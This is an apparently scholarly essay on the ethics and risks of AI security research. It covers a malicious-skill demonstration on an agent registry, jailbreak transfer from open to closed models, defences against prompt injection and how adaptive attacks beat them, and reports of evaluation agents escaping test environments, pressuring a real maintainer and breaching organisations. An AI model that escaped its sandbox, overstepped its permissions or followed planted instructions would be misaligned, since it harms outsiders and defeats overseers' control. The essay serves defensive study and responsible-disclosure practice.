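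Measurement can also turn up private data that nobody was looking for. When the team collected records from ClawHub, the registry's servers returned the email address behind each user's GitHub account, which the website doesn't show. A researcher who saves everything a server sends could end up with a list of skill authors' private email addresses. It is safer to decide in advance which fields the study needs and discard the rest before storing anything.

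The difference between measuring systems and entering them matters particularly for agents that their owners have left exposed to the internet. Holzbauer and colleagues cite a count of 55,561 OpenClaw installations from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Anyone can look up that number without accessing the machines. MITRE (2026), a non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who in January found hundreds of exposed control panels and was able to read stored credentials and give an agent commands. In its summary, MITRE does not mention permission from any owner. A researcher can set up and expose their own control panel to show what information it reveals.

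### A demonstration on strangers' computers

Neither a registry measurement nor a test on one's own machine shows how many people would run a malicious skill. Jamieson O'Reilly tried to find out directly. According to Krebs on Security (2026), he is a professional penetration tester, meaning that clients pay him to break into their systems, and the founder of the security firm DVULN. In January 2026 he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub.

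The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that anyone who used it saw a message saying they had just been harmlessly hacked. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, O'Reilly explained that he had used a flaw in the registry to push the skill's download count above 4,000, which sent it to the top of the charts. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

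MITRE dates the demonstration to 26 January and mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. O'Reilly manufactured that number, so it doesn't measure how many people were affected.

Reports conflict on the harm done. Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned Clawdbot Skill*, which reproduces MITRE's case record, states that the skill only contacted O'Reilly's server and warned the user. Coinlive, which relays cryptocurrency news, describes a skill of the same name as a Trojan that stole keys and caused real losses. O'Reilly's version is more credible because it is first-hand and matches MITRE's record, though MITRE may have relied partly on what he published.

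The demonstration showed that the registry would list a skill with a hidden function, that its download counts were easy to fake, and that real developers would run such a skill. O'Reilly could have established the first two without anyone else running the skill, by uploading it, showing the maintainer the false count, and taking it down.

Demonstrating the third point required human participants, but the point was already well known. O'Reilly himself told The Stack that users click "Allow" out of habit, and compared this to cookie banners and Windows Vista's security prompts. If he wanted evidence specifically about agents, he could have recruited volunteers in advance.

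With ClawHub's help, he could even have tested people without their knowledge at much lower risk. The registry could have shown a warning when someone pressed the download button, before any code reached their computer. This would have measured how many people were willing to download the skill, but not how many of them would run it.

The best argument for O'Reilly's approach is that people ignore warnings about attacks that might happen. The danger was real. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* dates the first malicious skill it lists on the same registry to 27 January, one day after MITRE's date for the demonstration, though this does not show that the thieves copied O'Reilly. The dates suggest that a few days of measurement would have proved the danger without a live test, but he could not have known that beforehand.

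O'Reilly also took care to limit the harm. He stopped the experiment and says he sent the project fixes for the flaws he found. The skill told people what had happened, a kind of debriefing that USENIX recommends after any study that uses deception. But a sensible developer who is told the hack was harmless can't simply believe it, since a real attacker could say the same. They might spend the afternoon changing passwords and explaining themselves to their employer's security team. O'Reilly also learned where some of these people were, presumably because their computers contacted his server. At an American university, a study like this would probably have counted as human-subjects research.

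The maintainer, Peter Steinberger, also had a stake in this. He complained publicly that people treated his free hobby project, less than three months old, like a multi-million-dollar business, and that security researchers were demanding payment. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger had been supportive and had quickly started on fixes. He may have been grateful for the bug report and still tired of the attention.

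The harm was probably small, and the warning was useful. But the live part is hard to justify as research, because O'Reilly used people who had no chance to refuse, mainly to dramatise what he could have shown without them. The hypocrite commits researchers made a similar choice with the Linux maintainers.

### When an agent leaves the test environment

O'Reilly chose to involve strangers. With agents, strangers can become involved even though the researcher decided against it.

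In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. One of these actions put pressure on a real maintainer who had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April.

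The rate of one in twelve wouldn't apply to other studies, because it depends on the models, the tasks and the network. But the Institute and Anthropic have far more experience of testing agents than a typical university group, so a small laboratory has little reason to assume that its own environment will contain its agents. If an agent starts writing to people, the ethics paperwork also becomes inaccurate, because a statement that a study involves no human subjects only describes what was planned.

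When a study has caused unexpected harm, USENIX asks researchers to take ownership of it, document it, and describe any steps they have taken to put it right. But USENIX explicitly says it is unethical to identify a possible harm, go ahead anyway, and then write about how others might avoid it. After the incidents of 2026, escape onto the internet is a foreseeable harm for anyone who gives an agent a network connection.

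### Checks before a run

The most important check is on the network. The environment should block every connection except those on a short written list. Before the agent starts, the researcher should test this by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the environment. Reading the settings isn't enough, because they can contain mistakes their author missed. If the experiment needs web pages, local copies are safer than the originals.

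The researcher should next check what the agent could use or give away. One of Wang and colleagues' scenarios had the agent upload its own access keys to an outside address. A test machine should therefore hold only accounts and keys created for the experiment, with as few permissions as possible, and the researcher should cancel them afterwards. Any personal data should also be invented, since a made-up passport and made-up customers will usually work as well as real ones.

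Every paid service needs a spending limit, preferably one that the provider enforces, because an agent stuck in a loop can send requests all night. A small pilot helps researchers choose the limit. Holzbauer and colleagues measured the cost of 20 of their project checks and found that each cost about one cent. The full sample of 3,000 cost about $24. A $50 limit would have been well above the actual cost and still stopped a runaway program early.

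Logs should record every action and every outside connection, and the agent must not be able to change them. In Wang and colleagues' deletion scenario, a hidden script wiped the agent's whole workspace and would have deleted any log kept there. Somebody also has to read the logs soon after each run, because a faulty evaluation is much harder to put right months later.

The team should write its stop rule before the first run, when nobody is yet hoping for one more result. A reasonable rule is to stop the whole series of runs if the agent contacts any address outside the approved list, messages a real person, or uses an account that isn't part of the test. Ending only that run would let the others continue under the same faulty settings.

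Finally, somebody has to be available to apply the rule whenever the agents are running, even overnight. That person needs the power to cut the connection without asking a supervisor, and a contact at each service the agents might disturb. Outsiders also need a way to reach the team. A name and email address in the test account's profile would let a maintainer who receives a strange message find out that it came from an experiment.

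These checks take perhaps a day for a small study. A model that only answers questions offline needs few of them, which is another reason to start with such a model.

### Licences, terms of service and the law

For an offline test, the main permission a researcher needs is the model's licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent the model's safety measures. Read literally, that rule could prohibit a jailbreak test on the researcher's own computer, even though such tests show whether the safety measures work. A researcher can ask the developer for written permission or choose a model with a more permissive licence.

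Hosted models and registries have terms of service, but USENIX doesn't treat every breach of them as unethical. It expects researchers to have at least assessed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate in their circumstances, and it accepts that they may not want to publish the details. This seems right, since a company could otherwise prevent critical research by banning it. But the risk often falls on whoever owns the account. A professor who asks a student to run hostile prompts from the student's own account puts the student's access at risk, and perhaps more.

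Breaching a contract is usually less serious than accessing a computer without authority. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the United Kingdom depends heavily on whether someone had authority to access the system. Wang and colleagues had that authority over their own Mac Mini, but a researcher who tries a key found in a stranger's skill, or gives commands to a stranger's exposed agent, probably doesn't have it.

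O'Reilly's demonstration is harder to classify because the people who used his skill chose to install it, but nobody had told them what it did. A court might not count that as permission. Researchers who plan anything similar should take legal advice first, especially as the users may live in several countries.

Under a US Justice Department policy adopted in 2022, federal prosecutors should decline cases where the evidence shows only good-faith security research, which must be done in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries.

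Companies can offer their own safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make this promise for safety testing and protect researchers from losing their accounts. A researcher should check that a company's promise covers AI behaviour such as jailbreaks, because companies wrote many of these policies for ordinary software flaws.

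A safe harbour also covers only what the company has the right to permit. Meta can permit attacks on Llama, but not on the systems of a shop that uses Llama. This is a serious limitation for open models, because the developer often doesn't control the systems where other people run them. A researcher who can't get permission from those people can usually build a copy of the system and attack that.

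## How publishing an attack can lower or raise risk

An experiment that harms nobody while it runs can still lead to harm after publication, because criminals can read the paper. The paper can also reach people who could fix the flaw. Researchers disagree about which group gains more. Some think publishing attacks is how defences improve, others think AI papers often help attackers more than defenders, and others think most attack papers change little for either side.

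### The case for publishing attacks

Computer security has a long tradition of openness, summed up in the slogan "no security through obscurity". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) compared it with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" and asked when each is right. Swire wrote in a mailing list announcement of the paper that both slogans "are often wrong".

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises an argument that an army gains little by publishing the location of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it. A software project gains more from disclosure, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and news of a flaw prompts programmers to repair it.

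Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) focuses on how much an attacker learns from each attack, one of the variables in Swire's paper. By this measure, open-weight models are much more like software than like minefields, because someone with a downloaded model can fail thousands of times in private and learn from each failure. Someone attacking a closed chatbot has to send suspicious messages to a company that may ban the account. An undisclosed weakness in an open model therefore probably won't stay secret for long if capable people are looking for it.

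Nicholas Carlini, who has published many attacks on machine-learning systems, defends the practice in *Why I attack* (2024). He was replying to Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist whose defences he had broken. Carlini believed Zhao thought he didn't care about improving security. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but he also thinks the work is important because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken".

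Some of his own cases support this. He and his co-authors found that, for under $100, they could tamper with the images used to train AI models. They told the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the attack became public. Another attack copied part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI changed its service before the researchers published. Someone else discovered the same attack independently and published it a week later, so silence would have kept it secret for only one more week.

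Carlini favours publication even more when nobody can repair the flaw. He helped break Glaze, a tool from Zhao's group that alters artists' pictures so that AI models trained on them perform badly. Artists can't update copies that other people have already saved, so anyone could collect protected pictures and wait for an attack. He concluded that he should publish as early as possible, because every day more artists might rely on a protection that didn't work.

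By contrast, he kept quiet for four years about a flaw he found as a student at Berkeley, which would have let him change other students' enrolment. The flaw was easy to patch, but the people who built the system had left, and students couldn't enrol any other way. Whether to publish in these cases seems to depend mainly on whether anyone can act on the news, even if they can't patch the flaw. Artists could stop relying on Glaze. Similarly, someone who runs a vulnerable open model can usually switch to another or remove the vulnerable model's access to their credit card.

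### Whether finding flaws pays at all

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned the assumption, shared by most of this tradition, that disclosing flaws reduces harm. He imagines a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher says nothing, perhaps nobody else will ever find it. If the researcher reports it and the vendor releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users install the fix late or never. Disclosure may therefore guarantee harm that might otherwise never have happened.

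His argument fits in one inequality. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, *A* the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and *S* the extra cost of secret attacks before the public finds out. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

*r*(*S* + *A*) > *A*.

The left side is the expected harm from not publishing, since a rediscovered flaw gets exploited in secret first and then becomes public anyway. The condition is hard to meet. The chance of rediscovery must be above 50% if the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, and above 83% if they would do a fifth as much.

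Rescorla had no direct measure of rediscovery, so he looked for signs that programs run out of flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the rate of discovery should fall. He found no clear decline in the records of four operating systems. He also analysed 1,391 flaws by age, and even his most favourable estimate was that finding half of a program's flaws takes about two and a half years. He concluded that the evidence didn't show that finding flaws was worth the effort, though he admitted that his data were poor.

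*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) gave direct evidence in reply. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws, of which 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft could usually record a second finder only while it was still working on the patch. Ozment also studied an early version of the OpenBSD operating system, using cleaner data than Rescorla's, and found some evidence that its flaws were running out. Later work confirmed the decline but found it was slower than he had first estimated.

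The Microsoft figure shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but the rate is still far below what the inequality usually requires. Research by RAND, a policy institute, also supports Rescorla's argument. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's estimates that flaws are rediscovered at a rate of about 5.7% per year and that an undisclosed flaw lasts 6.9 years on average. If that rate stayed constant, about a third of flaws would be rediscovered over the average lifetime. Disclosure would then reduce harm only if secret attacks did more than twice as much harm as public ones.

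Rescorla's argument holds up fairly well for a single flaw that users patch slowly. He accepted that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, and a registry that can remove a bad skill for everyone at once is a good example of such patching. In a 2004 exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security objected more broadly that "the good part comes when the security community learns from its mistakes".

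The case for publishing a flaw is stronger when other programmers can learn from it. In the early 2010s Carlini found about a hundred flaws in web applications, and he usually reported them without publishing because nobody else would have learned much. When he found that over half of the browser extensions in one study had weaknesses, he warned their developers and then published, because fixing those extensions would not have stopped other programmers from making the same mistakes.

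Rediscovery is probably more common for attacks on open models than for ordinary software flaws. Ozment suggests that people find the same flaws when they use similar tools, search a small area, or look for more flaws of a newly discovered type. All three are common in this field, where many groups test the same few popular models with the same published methods.

### Why AI papers may favour attackers

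Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI initially released only part of it in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he wrote that it carried dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to it.

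These critics borrowed arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the arguments fit AI. A programmer can often write a software patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

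Many misuses of AI, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the effect of publishing AI research on security will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", more often than in computer security.

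They were mainly thinking about people who misuse AI. An attack paper is usually about a flaw in an AI product, which is closer to the software case because the product's developer can work on the flaw, though they may not be able to fix it completely. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that fixes for such models are "often neither straightforward nor easily implemented", and that developers can't ensure that improvements reach everyone who has built on a model.

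Their paper argues against releasing the weights of some future models, so not all of it applies to attack papers. They note that anyone with a model's weights can disable its safeguards, so a criminal who wants harmful text from a downloaded model gains little from a newly published jailbreak. The jailbreak is more useful against a shop's chatbot or a stranger's agent, because the criminal doesn't control that copy of the model. The worry about slow fixes therefore applies mostly to models that other people run.

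### The factors that decide the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends first on whether they already have the knowledge, or would soon find it or hear it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all potential attackers, not just the most capable. Most petty fraudsters won't know about a weakness in a popular shopping agent before a paper describes it, though an intelligence agency may have known long before.

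The risk also depends on who can use the knowledge. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". More attackers fall within it if the paper comes with a program that anyone can run. Even research on defences can help attackers. The makers of Grover, an AI system for writing fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they filtered out the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

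Defenders may already have the knowledge too. A large company with its own AI researchers, such as Facebook in Shevlane and Dafoe's example, might find the flaw without outside help. But the defenders of an agent ecosystem include hobbyists who write skills, and these hobbyists may never hear of a flaw unless somebody publishes it.

If a published attack is new to defenders, whether publication lowers risk also depends on how many people look for a fix and whether the fix works. Several research groups will probably study a flaw in a model with millions of users, but there may be nobody working on a flaw in an abandoned skill. A registry can often correct a mistake in its upload checks, but prompt injection may be harder to fix because it may result from how language models process text. Detecting the attack is sometimes enough, but not if the detector also blocks too much ordinary use.

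Finally, the fix has to reach users. ClawHub can hide a malicious skill from new users at once, but it can't make a thousand people replace the model on their own computers. Some won't hear about the problem, and others will keep the old model because it works well enough.

### Papers that add little

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. The same test applies to attack papers. If fifty papers already explain how to jailbreak a model by asking it to play a role, the marginal risk of the fifty-first is probably small, even if its examples look alarming.

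The marginal benefit of publishing an attack may be small too. In the blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the researcher Javier Rando complains that jailbreak research has become a new "ImageNet competition", after a contest in which teams tried to beat one another's image-recognition scores. Early jailbreak papers showed that safeguards were fragile and that attackers could automate their work. Many later papers only raised the success rate of a known attack by a few percentage points. Rando notes that researchers still test models with GCG, an early automated attack, instead of its slightly better successors. He advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks unless there is a strong case for a particular one.

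He objects to such papers mainly because he thinks they waste effort, not because he thinks they are dangerous. He still wants attacks that reveal a new kind of weakness, break a defence with a serious claim to be robust, or test new systems such as agents. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, he responds to colleagues who say that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. He largely agrees but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. He thanks Carlini for feedback on his drafts. Someone can value attack research and still think many attack papers aren't valuable.

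Judging a paper by its marginal risk is harder to reconcile with Shevlane and Dafoe, who deliberately exclude two common excuses for publication, that another group will soon publish the same result and that earlier papers already contain most of it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If each of forty papers makes an attack one percentage point more effective, every author can truthfully call their contribution small, but together the papers may turn a nuisance into a serious threat.

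When judging the risk of publishing an attack, researchers have good reason to ignore what others might publish, since those others could choose not to, but less reason to ignore what others have already published. Nobody can withdraw fifty papers that are already online, and ignoring them would make the fifty-first look more dangerous than it is. A sensible compromise is to count past papers as part of the present situation, but to ask what would happen if everyone with a similar small improvement published it.

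### A calculation with invented numbers

A calculation shows how these positions can each be right about different papers. Let *q* be the share of attackers who can use a flaw if nobody publishes it, and *p* the share who can use it after publication. Let *g* be the share of deployments (copies in use) that are protected without publication, and *f* the share that are protected with it. Protection can mean a patch, a filter, or a switch to another model.

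If attackers choose targets at random, harm occurs when an attacker who can use the flaw meets a deployment without protection. Expected harm is then proportional to *q*(1 − *g*) without publication and *p*(1 − *f*) with it. Publication lowers harm when

*p*(1 − *f*) < *q*(1 − *g*).

On this scale, harm is 1 if every attacker can use the flaw and no deployment is protected against it. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

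| Flaw | *q* | *g* | *p* | *f* | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry flaw that gets fixed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| New flaw in released weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Flaw of a known kind | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Publishing the registry flaw triples the number of attackers who can use it, but harm still falls by a third because most deployments get protection. Security researchers usually have this kind of situation in mind.

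Publishing the new flaw in released weights helps attackers exactly as much, but harm triples because people keep using the copies they already have, so publication protects nobody new. Shevlane and Dafoe worry about this case. With these attackers, publication would reduce harm only if it brought protection to more than 70% of deployments.

For the flaw of a known kind, harm falls by only about 5%, since most attackers could use it anyway. Publication reduces harm if just over 10% of deployments end up protected. If the paper led nobody to add protection, leaving it at 5%, harm would rise slightly, to about 0.86. An author with a minor attack can therefore affect whether the paper does good or harm by including a defence that people will use.

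### The benefit to later models

The calculation so far covers only deployments of the current model, but publication can also help developers avoid the flaw in later models. For the new flaw in released weights, publication raises present harm by 0.54 (from 0.27 to 0.81), so it must prevent at least that much later harm, measured on the same scale, to break even.

Suppose the next model has as many deployments as the current one, and would have the same flaw if nobody published. If the share of attackers who can use the flaw stayed at 0.3, the flaw would cause 0.27 of harm in the next model. Even a complete fix would prevent only half the required amount of harm, so it would have to protect two such generations.

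The result changes if rediscovery would have raised the share of attackers who can use the flaw to 60% by the time of the next model. Without publication, that model would then suffer 0.54 of harm, so a complete fix would exactly offset the present damage. A partial fix that protected 80% of deployments would leave 0.18 of harm if 90% of attackers knew the method. That fix would prevent 0.36 of harm, so the next model would need 1.5 times as many deployments for publication to break even.

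Publishing an attack can lower risk by reaching developers who wouldn't otherwise hear of the flaw. A private message is enough if only one company could use the lesson, but a researcher can't privately warn everyone around the world who will later build models and agents. Publication is therefore more useful for a new kind of flaw than for one company's isolated mistake.

### What the calculation leaves out

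The calculation compares publication only with silence. A private report about the registry flaw might lead to the same fix without informing more attackers, and harm would then be 0.06 instead of 0.18. Publishing afterwards would need a separate justification, such as helping other registries avoid the mistake. In practice, the fix may reveal the flaw to attackers who study it.

Assuming that attackers choose targets at random also makes publication look safer than it is, because some attackers can search for deployments that still lack the fix. In the extreme case, every attacker who can use the flaw finds an unprotected target, and harm depends only on the number of such attackers. Publication would then triple the harm even from the registry flaw.

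If the registry needs a month to protect 80% of its users, the first few days after publication will look more like the second row of the table than the first, and a fast attacker could do most of the damage in those days.

The shares also leave out differences between people. One skilled thief may steal more than a hundred amateurs do, and many people who could use an attack don't want to. Protection may also go mainly to companies with security staff, while the hobbyists who remain exposed lose the most. Average harm could fall while the hobbyists became worse off, which would conflict with *The Menlo Report*'s principle of justice.

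The calculation also omits benefits unrelated to security. Shevlane and Dafoe leave these benefits out of their analysis but say they could outweigh a loss of security. An attack paper may explain how a model processes images, or give buyers a reason not to trust a company's claims.

Researchers rarely know the numbers. Criminals don't report what they have discovered, so *q* is particularly hard to estimate, and researchers who want to publish have an incentive to assume that attackers already know. Trying several values shows how much the estimate matters. With the other registry numbers unchanged, publication reduces harm only if more than 20% of attackers could already use the flaw. A researcher who can't tell whether the share is 10% or 50% doesn't yet know whether publishing would help.

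## What the evidence says about attackers and defences

Researchers can check some of these guesses against experiments and records of real attacks. Attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, although usually less often than on other open models. Most of the published defences in one large retest failed against a determined attacker. The evidence about criminals is harder to interpret. They copy simple public attacks, but a large campaign against people who install agent skills seems to have needed no academic research.

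### From open models to closed ones

If attacks transfer from open models to closed ones, a paper about a small open model concerns ChatGPT's customers too.

In 2024, image jailbreaks seemed to transfer rarely from one model to another. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. They altered a single image until it got a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, then showed it to other models. The image always worked on the model it was built for but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same image encoder. Images built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

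The exceptions were pairs of nearly identical models. When two models started from the same components and differed only in that one had extra training data, an image built on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on. This could matter to companies that adapt a released model by training it a little further, though transfer also weakened as training went on. The experiment tested only open models, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly don't claim that transfer is impossible.

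*Multi-Faceted Attack*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues, reports what looks like the opposite result. The attack combined an altered image, a reworded request and text meant to get past content filters. A majority vote of five people decided whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request. The attack succeeded 58.5% of the time on average across 17 models. The paper gives an average of 52.8% for the nine commercial models, but the individual results in its table average 52.2%.

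The two papers conflict less than these numbers suggest, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether an image would transfer without any change to the words. Yang and colleagues also tested their image alone on six open models, one of which supplied the image encoder they used to build it. On the other five, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 14.5% to 53.5%. That is far more transfer than the earlier study found, though the rate for Llama 3.2 rose only from 10% to 17.5%. But across the six models, rewording the request was slightly more effective than the image, and an attacker doesn't need an open model to do that. The 52.8% is therefore good evidence that commercial safeguards fail, but weaker evidence about transfer.

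Three newer papers separate the factors better. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) built image jailbreaks on the open model Qwen-VL and tried them on closed models. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built text jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B and also tried them on closed models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model would describe a different image, and tested 1,000 image pairs on each target model.

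| Test | Attack | What counted as success | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Image and text | A harmful answer | GPT-4.1 20.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.5%, Grok-2 Vision 90.0% |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Image | A harmful answer | GPT-4o 17.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Text | A harmful answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2% |
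| Jia and colleagues | Image | A description of the wrong subject | GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%, Claude Opus 5 75.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |

The success rates in the last row are the highest on recent models, partly because the test was easier to pass. An attack succeeded if a judging model rated the description as having the same main subject as the attacker's target picture. Success rates depend heavily on how strict the test is. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older image attacks all scored 0.0% on closed models when the description had to be nearly identical to a description of the target picture.

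A wrong description isn't a jailbreak, and it matters mainly when an agent acts on it, as in the simulated shop.

In a test by Wu and colleagues, closed models resisted jailbreaks better than open ones. The researchers don't know whether the reason is filters, size or safety training. On the open models they highlight, jailbreaks succeeded 41.2% to 60.6% of the time, but these rates don't measure transfer alone. The same prompts had already succeeded 16% to 35% of the time before any tuning, so the tuning added roughly 20 to 28 percentage points. The original prompts probably account for some of the success on closed models too.

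A 20.8% success rate is also less safe than it sounds, because attackers can try again. If five different prompts each had an independent 20.8% chance of success, at least one would work about 69% of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and the company might ban the account after the second attempt.

Newer models may resist old attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models withstood transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models did. But attacks also improve. Jia and colleagues' method succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 25.0% for the strongest earlier method they tried. A company that tested Luna only with the earlier method would have underestimated how vulnerable it was.

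The choice of open model also affects how well attacks transfer. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset of 47,524 attacks. They started with six open models and then concentrated on the four whose attacks transferred best. A researcher who finds no transfer from one unsuitable open model shouldn't conclude that closed models are safe from transferred attacks.

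On this evidence, researchers who develop an attack on an open model should count users of closed models among the people the attack might affect. They can't predict the size of the effect from the open model alone, but they can often measure it with a modest number of prompts, if the provider's terms allow the test.

### What criminals have used

Koi's count of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub was an early one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the February 2026 campaign, known as ClawHavoc, involved at least 1,184 skills. The security company Antiy traced them to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677 (57%).

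The people behind ClawHavoc probably didn't need any published research. According to Koi, the skills posed as useful tools, many of them for cryptocurrency, and told users to install an extra program, which then stole their passwords. Criminals had tricked people with fake installers long before agents existed. On Macs, ClawHavoc used a program that other criminals already sold by subscription. The deception worked mainly on people, so the thieves didn't have to know anything about how language models work.

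The demonstrations came early enough to have had some influence on the ClawHavoc attackers. Li and colleagues report that security researchers demonstrated ransomware inside a skill in December 2025, and O'Reilly's demonstration on the registry followed in January. But a popular new registry with few checks is an obvious target, and thieves had been uploading hostile packages to ordinary software registries for years. The demonstrations may have drawn attention to skills, but they probably taught the attackers little about theft.

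The useful defences against such a campaign also owe little to academic research. A limit on how many skills a new account may upload would have stopped most of the 677, although the thieves could have got around it by opening more accounts.

Skills have continued to attract thieves. Li and colleagues also describe a campaign in July 2026 that passed 1.7 million installations before someone disrupted it. It collected login keys from programmers' computers and automated build systems. The number of victims is probably much smaller than 1.7 million, since a build system may install the same package many times a day, and O'Reilly had already shown how easily someone could inflate ClawHub's download counts. But the theft would be serious even if there were only 17,000 victims, 1% of the installation count.

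Other evidence suggests that criminals copy what is public and easy. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes hackers who tried to jailbreak Gemini with publicly available prompts, making only small changes, and failed. These prompts circulate on forums and social media as well as in papers, so the report doesn't show that the hackers had read any research. It also covers only the attempts that Google noticed, which would tend to be clumsier.

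Similarly, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) that criminals who made fake login pages confused an image-based detector with simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, rather than the mathematical methods from academic papers. This is reassuring about the past, but the criminals may have used simple tricks only because they worked. If companies learn to stop those tricks, the academic methods will become more attractive, and by then the papers and code will have been online for years.

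After researchers published work on how open models refuse requests, other people used it to remove the models' safety training and publicly released many altered copies.

People have also used prompt injection outside security research. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI reviewers to praise them. Most were in computer science, so the people responsible may well have learnt the technique from colleagues' work. They weren't criminals in the usual sense, but they are a good example of people who had a motive and needed only the idea, since the technique takes one sentence.

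### Retesting published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 new defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but in the retest most let through more than 90%.

The difference came largely from how each side tested. Many researchers had tested their defences by replaying a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues used both automated methods and people to carry out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence, tries something, looks at the result, and adjusts.

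Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, help a model distinguish its user's request from the material it reads. The success rate of attacks from the standard list was as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks raised it above 95% for both defences. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to ignore planted instructions. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. Filters that inspect text for signs of attack did little better. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters in the study, let through 71% of attacks.

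A defence called MELON partly depended on attackers not knowing how it worked. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% of the time with it. Secrecy gave some protection, but not enough to rely on, and the design was already public.

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together broke every defence in every scenario, while the automated search had a 69% success rate. The comparison slightly favours the humans, since a task counted if any one of them solved it. Still, it suggests that a defence tested only with software hasn't been tested very hard. Because of the competition, the paper couldn't use the usual statement about human subjects. Its ethics section says that participation was voluntary and that people knew the purpose and risks.

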